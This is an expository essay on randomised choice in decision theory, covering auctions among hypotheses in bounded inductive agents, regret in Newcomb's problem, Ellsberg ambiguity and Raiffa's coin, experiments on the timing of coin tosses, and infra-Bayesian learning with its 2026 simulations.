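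In the simplified offer, one hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises a reward of 1/2. The safe option always pays this, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 1/2. To avoid overestimating, the agent must earn an average of at least 1/2, which it can do only by taking the safe option almost every time. Another hypothesis may recommend the risky option and promise 1, but the agent gets nothing whenever it tests this. The agent never has to consider what the risky option would have paid in a round when it chose the safe one.

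The agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth, but every hypothesis receives a small allowance so that the agent will test it again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test it.

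The promises let an agent compare rules fairly without randomising. Suppose an agent is offered a set of numbers in each round and receives whichever it chooses. It compares two rules, one that takes the largest number and one that takes a smaller one. If it happens to test the first rule only when all the numbers are small, the second may look better. Choosing at random which rule to test would remove this bias, as in a medical trial. Oesterheld and colleagues instead remove it by comparing each rule's reward with what the rule promised for that round.

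They also use a version of Newcomb's problem to argue that minimising regret can be a bad goal. The agent has two options and takes the first, which corresponds to taking one box, with probability p. The first option is worth 1/4 + p/2, and the second is worth p/4 more. The agent's average reward is 1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4, and its regret for not always taking the second option is p²/4.

| Probability of the first option | Average reward | Regret |
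|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Reward and regret both increase with p, so an agent that minimises its regret also minimises its reward. In a variant where the two options are always worth the same, every agent has zero regret, but only an agent that always takes the first option gets the highest reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take one box, because doing so yields the reward predicted by the hypothesis that recommends it.

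This argument counts against regret but not against randomising, since an agent that maximises advance value would also set p to 1 here and would still toss a coin in Death in Damascus. Oesterheld and colleagues have a separate objection to assuming that an agent has independent randomness. They accept that artificial agents almost always have it in practice. To predict such an agent's draws, an adversary would need its code, the exact state of its machine, and any unpredictable input, such as a video stream or the output of a hardware random number generator. But they think a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent will face. One can imagine an agent with no independent source of randomness, and they find it odd for a theory of learning to depend on such cases being rare at present.

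Their theory therefore covers agents that cannot randomise, but it does not require agents that can randomise to do so well. In a game against another player, it guarantees only what the best deterministic action would earn if the opponent knew it in advance. In matching pennies, this is the payoff from losing every round. A deterministic player who always loses can meet both conditions by estimating that it will lose, since every hypothesis that predicts a higher payoff fails whenever the player tests it. The same player could break even on average by choosing with a fair coin hidden from the opponent.

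## Worst-case planning and whether nature moves before or after the coin

Flipping a coin can also protect an agent that has no opponent but does not know the odds. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, adapt a thought experiment that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones. A second holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. A person bets on white, green or yellow and wins a prize if a ball of that colour comes out of its urn.

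Many people bet on white, which no single set of probabilities can justify. If they think yellow has a probability above 49%, yellow is a better bet than white. Otherwise, green has at least 51% and is the better bet. Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities ambiguity, and people who avoid it ambiguity-averse.

### Maximin expected utility

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that such a person has a set M of probability distributions in mind instead of just one. She values an action a by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set,

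min_{μ∈M} E_μ[u(a)], where E_μ[u(a)] = Σ_s μ(s) u(a, s),

and picks the action for which this number is highest. The rule is called maximin expected utility. If M contains every possible mix of green and yellow, the rule gives white a value of 0.49 and the other two bets a value of 0. It is less cautious than plain maximin, which ignores probabilities and looks only at the worst outcome.

Zollman applies the rule to his traveller. Bad weather is coming, and she knows only that the probability of a delay is between 0.2 and 0.7. The table uses the same utilities as before.

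| | Delay has probability 0.2 | Delay has probability 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trip | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Long trip | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Short trip with probability 3/13 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The short trip does badly if delays are likely and the long trip does worse if they are unlikely, so mixing them makes the expected result depend less on how likely delays are. The traveller therefore strictly prefers this biased coin to either booking, even though nobody is trying to predict her choice.

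An agent can find its best mixture by linear programming. The program finds the largest number G such that some mixture earns at least G under each of the most extreme distributions in the set. *Decision making under incomplete data using the imprecise Dirichlet model* (Utkin and Augustin, 2005) shows this for one family of such sets.

### Raiffa's coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that anyone with a coin can get rid of the ambiguity. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a person wins 1 for correctly naming the colour drawn. Let r be the share of red balls, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Naming red is worth r and naming black is worth 1 − r, so either bet has a worst case of 0. If she tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, her expected winnings are

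½r + ½(1 − r) = ½,

whatever r is. In the version with white balls, the same coin wins 50% of the time and beats the 49% bet.

Letting a coin choose which colour to bet on works if the mix of balls in the urn cannot depend on how the coin lands, for example because it was fixed before the toss. If somebody fills the urn after seeing the coin, they can put in only balls of the other colour, and the person betting always loses.

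Game theorists treat the unknown state as the move of an imaginary player called nature. If nature has to move without seeing the draw, a policy σ guarantees the minimum of an average:

min_{μ∈M} Σ_a σ(a) E_μ[u(a)].

If nature can move after seeing the draw, it can pick a different distribution for each action, and the policy guarantees only the average of the minima:

Σ_a σ(a) min_{μ∈M} E_μ[u(a)].

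| Probability of naming red | Minimum of the average | Average of the minima |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Randomising cannot raise the average of the minima above the value of the best single action, because each action has a fixed value, as it does with a draw-reading predictor. Here that value is the action's worst case. Randomising can help under the minimum of the average, because nature must choose one distribution for the whole policy, and a distribution that is bad for one action may be good for another. Nature then acts as a minimising predictor, and naming red with probability x is worth min(x, 1 − x), as in the two-box game.

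The two formulas agree if a single distribution is the worst for every action the policy uses. The gap between them also shrinks as the agent learns about the urn. In Utkin and Augustin's model, an agent that has seen n red balls in N draws gives red a probability between n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s), where s measures its caution. With s = 2 and four red balls in eight draws, the range is from 0.4 to 0.6. Either fixed bet then guarantees 0.4, so the coin adds only 0.1. After six red balls in eight draws, naming red guarantees 0.6, and using a coin doesn't improve that guarantee.

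### The dispute over the order of moves

Economists agree that tossing a coin to choose a colour removes the ambiguity if the toss comes after the ball is drawn, because the person then has an even chance whichever colour came out. They disagree about a toss before the draw, which leaves the person with an ordinary bet on red or black whose odds are still unknown.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the coin toss is modelled. Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, study people whose probabilities for an event and its opposite may add up to less than 1. Such people can strictly prefer to randomise in Anscombe and Aumann's framework, where chance devices are separate from the unknown state. In Savage's framework, where the result of the toss is part of the state, they are indifferent to randomising unless they prefer one of two devices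 with the same probabilities.

Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, traces Raiffa's conclusion to an axiom of Anscombe and Aumann's called reversal of order. Compare Raiffa's coin with a coin that directly decides whether the person gets 1 or 0. For each colour of ball, both give her 1 with probability one half, and the axiom therefore makes her indifferent between them. But after Raiffa's toss she holds an ambiguous bet, and after the other she holds a known payment. Saito replaces the axiom with a weaker one and obtains a weighted average of the two formulas:

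δ × (minimum of the average) + (1 − δ) × (average of the minima).

Raiffa's coin is then worth δ/2. A person with δ = 1 agrees with Raiffa, a person with δ = 0 sees no point in tossing the coin, and a person with a negative δ dislikes tossing it.

Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, divide nature's move into two. Nature picks a scenario, which is a set of distributions, before the person moves, and picks one distribution from that scenario afterwards. The coin protects her only against the earlier choice. Suppose the urn is either mostly red, with r between 0.6 and 0.9, or mostly black, with r between 0.1 and 0.4. If nature has picked the mostly black scenario, it can still lower r to 0.1 when the coin selects red, or raise it to 0.4 when the coin selects black. The coin is then worth ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.35, and it is worth the same in the mostly red scenario.

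| What nature can still choose after the toss | Fixed bet | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The exact mix within its scenario | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Any mix between 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Tossing a coin may even leave the agent worse off. In *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, Akita and Nakamura (2025) consider someone who can bet on the temperature in Athens or in Beijing and knows little about either. If she tosses a coin to choose the city, she has to think about both climates, and she still ends up with an ambiguous bet. In their model, she can narrow her set of distributions at a cost. Suppose that thinking about a city raises the guaranteed value of betting on it from $20 to $50, but costs her the equivalent of $10. If she chooses one city and thinks only about that one, she gets $40. If she tosses a coin, the best she can do is think about both cities, which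 leaves her with $30.

If the urn has already been filled, Raiffa seems to be right about the value of the plan, because a person who tosses a coin has exactly an even chance of winning whatever the mix. She could value her plan at 0 only if she feared that the urn's contents would change with the coin. The other side has a better argument about what happens after the coin lands. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, show that a dynamically consistent person, whose later preferences agree with her earlier plan, must be indifferent to a coin tossed before the state is settled. In Raiffa's example, if she will value her bet at 0 however the coin lands, she cannot consistently value the toss at ½.

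### Experiments on the order of moves

Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, tested whether the order matters to people. Each of their 434 subjects saw two bags of two chips each. One bag held one red chip and one blue chip, and the other held an unknown combination. A correct bet paid €10 on a chip from the known bag and €10.20 on a chip from the unknown bag, so anyone who chose the known bag accepted a smaller prize to avoid ambiguity.

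In the control group, subjects picked a colour and then a bag. In the other groups, they chose a bag for red and a bag for blue, and a die decided which choice counted. A subject who picked the unknown bag both times therefore had an even chance of winning whatever the bag contained, as with Raiffa's coin. The experimenters rolled the die either before the subjects chose, with the result sealed in an envelope, or after drawing the chips.

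If people considered each choice separately, the die would make no difference. If they combined the choices but averaged the minima, only a die rolled after the draw would make them less cautious. If the order did not matter to them, a die rolled either before or after the draw would make them less cautious.

| | Subjects | Always chose the known bag |
|---|---|---|
| One choice, no die | 84 | 50% |
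| Die rolled before the choices | 87 | 28.7% |
| Die rolled after the chips were drawn | 87 | 25.3% |

Both dice reduced the caution by almost half, and the difference between them was not significant. Two more groups, who made six choices each, gave similar results. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects considered each choice separately, while the rest combined them and ignored the order. Subjects who chose at random would also have produced rates of 50% and 25%, but they would have picked all four combinations of bags equally often, and these subjects did not.

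A follow-up with 215 subjects varied when the experimenter filled the unknown bag. On Saito's and Ke and Zhang's accounts, a die rolled before the bag is filled should give no protection. But the rate of caution was 11 percentage points lower with such a die than without one. The evidence is weak (p = 0.093), partly because the pandemic ended the study early.

Other experiments found more varied preferences. In one by Dominiak and Schnedler, tabulated by Saito, 17 of the 35 ambiguity-averse subjects were indifferent to a coin tossed before the ball was drawn. Some of the rest liked it and others disliked it.

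Baillon and colleagues assigned the coin toss to their subjects, whereas Kuzmics and colleagues made it optional. Subjects could bet on white, green or yellow, or let somebody else toss a coin between green and yellow after the draw and place the bet for them. Some subjects first watched one or both of two videos. One explained that the coin wins half the time whichever ball comes out, which is the intuition behind the minimum of the average. The other explained that nobody knows the chance of winning once the coin has landed, which is the intuition behind the average of the minima.

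| | Chose the coin | Chose white |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 26% | 37% |
| Video about the balls | 67% | 29% |
| Video about the coin | 41% | 41% |
| Both videos | 55% | 23% |

Most subjects therefore did not see the benefit of the coin on their own, and many changed their minds after hearing an argument. When the coin was not on offer and the videos only suggested imagining one, 58% of those who watched both videos chose white, compared with 45% of those who watched neither. This increase may be due to chance, which suggests that imagining a coin flip is a poor substitute for having somebody else carry one out.

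### Regret after the toss

Zollman objects to maximin randomising because of what happens after the toss. The traveller asks a friend to toss the biased coin and book whichever trip it selects. Before the toss, her plan guarantees 0.69. If she learns that the coin selected the short trip, her guarantee drops to 0.30, and she wishes she had booked the long one. Even if she learns that it selected the long trip, her guarantee drops to 0.66, and she would like to toss again. She would therefore rather not hear the result. Zollman notes that several defenders of imprecise probabilities reject the maximin rule for broadly these reasons.

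The man in Damascus had a similar problem with his fair coin, but his came from a predictor's response to his policy, while the traveller's comes entirely from the way she evaluates bets. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that in Ellsberg's problem, a person who keeps wanting to toss again may eventually give up and bet on white.

One reply is to make the toss binding. The traveller's friend can book the trip without telling her which one it is, and the experimenters placed their subjects' bets for them. She then gets the guarantee she planned for. But a binding toss only prevents her from acting on her regret, and it doesn't help an agent that has to carry out its own decision.

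Another reply is to change how the agent updates its beliefs. Aryal and colleagues use a rule that keeps a record of what the agent's plan would have earned if events had gone differently. For each distribution μ in the set, after an event L, the agent adds together

μ(L) × (expected utility now) + (1 − μ(L)) × (expected utility of its plan if L had not happened),

and only then looks for the worst distribution. Suppose the person with Raiffa's coin planned to name red on heads and black on tails, and the coin lands heads.

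| Option after heads | Value if the share of red is r | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Name red, as planned | ½r + ½(1 − r) = ½ | ½ |
| Name black | ½(1 − r) + ½(1 − r) = 1 − r | 0 |
| Toss again | ¼ + ½(1 − r) | ¼ |

She now strictly prefers to follow the coin. An urn with few red balls is bad for her on heads, but it would have been good on tails, and the rule includes both outcomes. Aryal and colleagues then rescale the values, which does not change their order.

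The rule is consistent over time, but it requires her to care about winnings she can no longer receive. A critic can object that the coin has landed heads, so what she would have won on tails is irrelevant, much as a follower of CDT says that Death has already set out. Under the rule, she can also stick to her plan and still value the toss, despite the result by Eichberger and colleagues, because her preferences after heads depend on what would have happened on tails. If they depended only on the bet in front of her, her worst case would again be 0.

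### Infra-Bayesianism

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning built on this rule. A Bayesian learner can count on good results if its prior gives the true environment positive probability, but no agent can include among its hypotheses a complete description of a world that contains itself and other things at least as complicated. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions and may describe only one property of the environment. For example, it might specify that the ball is red in every even-numbered round and leave the other rounds unspecified.

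The agent plans as if an adversary, nicknamed Murphy, picks the worst distribution that the hypothesis allows. If a hypothesis is true and belongs to a learnable class, a sufficiently patient agent eventually does at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees. In the example, the agent learns to name red in the even rounds, whatever happens in the odd ones.

Kosoy and Appel's founding posts consider only deterministic policies, although randomising can raise the guarantee in their theory. For a deterministic policy, the minimum of the average and the average of the minima are the same, so there is no need to specify whether Murphy sees the draw. The agent also loses little from the restriction, because it can use a random device in the environment. For example, it can observe a random bit and follow the rule "name red on 1 and black on 0", which is deterministic even though the resulting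 action is uncertain in advance.

Whether the bit is hidden then becomes a question about the environment. Following the bit guarantees ½ if every distribution in a hypothesis makes the bit fair and independent of the urn, but it guarantees nothing if the hypothesis lets the urn depend on the bit arbitrarily. An intermediate hypothesis might limit this dependence so that the agent wins at least 40% of the time. The agent can learn from its winnings how far to rely on the bit, instead of assuming from the start that the bit is hidden, as it would if it put the minimum outside the average.

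### Predictors as contradictions

Infra-Bayesianism represents a predictor by building the prediction into the environment. The hypothesis contains one environment for each policy the agent might have, with that policy as the prediction. If the agent takes an action the built-in policy would not take, the history ends and the agent receives an infinite reward, which Kosoy and Appel call Nirvana. Murphy, the adversary that picks the worst environment for the agent, therefore avoids any environment in which the prediction could turn out wrong.

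| | Environment built for one-boxing | Environment built for two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. It doesn't need a theory of what its choice causes or indicates, because the worst case for each policy is the environment that predicted that policy correctly.

An external coin fits into the same scheme. In Death in Damascus, the man's possible policies include always going to Aleppo, always staying in Damascus and following the coin. If he follows the coin, an environment built for a fixed city would be wrong half the time and so give him a chance of Nirvana. Murphy therefore picks the environment built for following the coin. In that environment Death knows the man's rule, but if the hypothesis also specifies that Death cannot see the coin, the man survives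 half the time.

A predictor that responds to the agent's internal probabilities is harder to learn about. The agent sees only which action each draw produced, and it may never observe what the predictor would do if the probabilities were different. A set of distributions can describe such a predictor, but only in a fairly complex way.

The method can fail when a prediction concerns a situation that never arises. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, as in Arntzenius's example, and the million is there only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Even if the agent intends to do this, Murphy can pick an environment built for an agent that would take both boxes, in which the million is missing. The agent never sees a full box, so it can never prove the prediction wrong. No policy guarantees it more than $1,000.

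A little noise solves the problem if the agent plays many times. In a later version of the theory, a contradiction counts as the best ordinary outcome rather than an infinite reward. Suppose the predictor fills the box by mistake 1% of the time. An environment that keeps mispredicting the agent has a 37% chance of getting through 100 rounds without a contradiction, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. Murphy then does better by predicting correctly, and over enough rounds the best policy is to leave the $1,000.

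### The 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. In one test, the agent can pull either of two levers. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities may change every round. The agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4 per round. It has no reason to toss a coin, because both levers have the same worst-case environment, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. It keeps pulling the second lever even if the first has been paying more, because the first lever's probability could drop to 0.3 once the agent switches.

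Another test measured how much worse the agent does because of this caution. In a "risky" world, the better of two levers sometimes causes a loss of 1,000, and in a "safe" world it never does. The test compared the infra-Bayesian agent, which did not assign a probability to the world being risky, with Bayesian agents that did.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
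| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 |

Planning for the worst case protected the agent from a badly wrong estimate, but it was expensive in worlds that were nearly always safe.

The test of policy dependence was the version of Newcomb's problem mentioned earlier, with prizes of 10 and 1. If the agent takes one box with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability

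p(2α − 1) + ½(2 − 2α).

The predictor behaves as if it samples from the agent's policy with probability 2α − 1 and otherwise guesses by tossing a fair coin. The agent's advance value is therefore

V = 10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p.

This is a straight line in p, so randomising never strictly helps. The line slopes upwards when α is above 0.55 and downwards when it is below. With an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box is worth 9 and always taking both is worth 2. At exactly 0.55, every policy is worth 5.5. In the simulations, the agent switched at this threshold, and its average earnings over 1,000 episodes matched the formula. The threshold is higher than the 0.5005 of the original story because the opaque box here holds only ten times as much as the other box, not a thousand times.

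This calculation does not use worst-case reasoning, and any agent that maximised advance value would make the same choices. The program gives the environment both the agent's policy and the action drawn from it, but the predictor's formula uses only the policy. The draw is therefore hidden from the predictor by construction, and the agent did not have to discover this.
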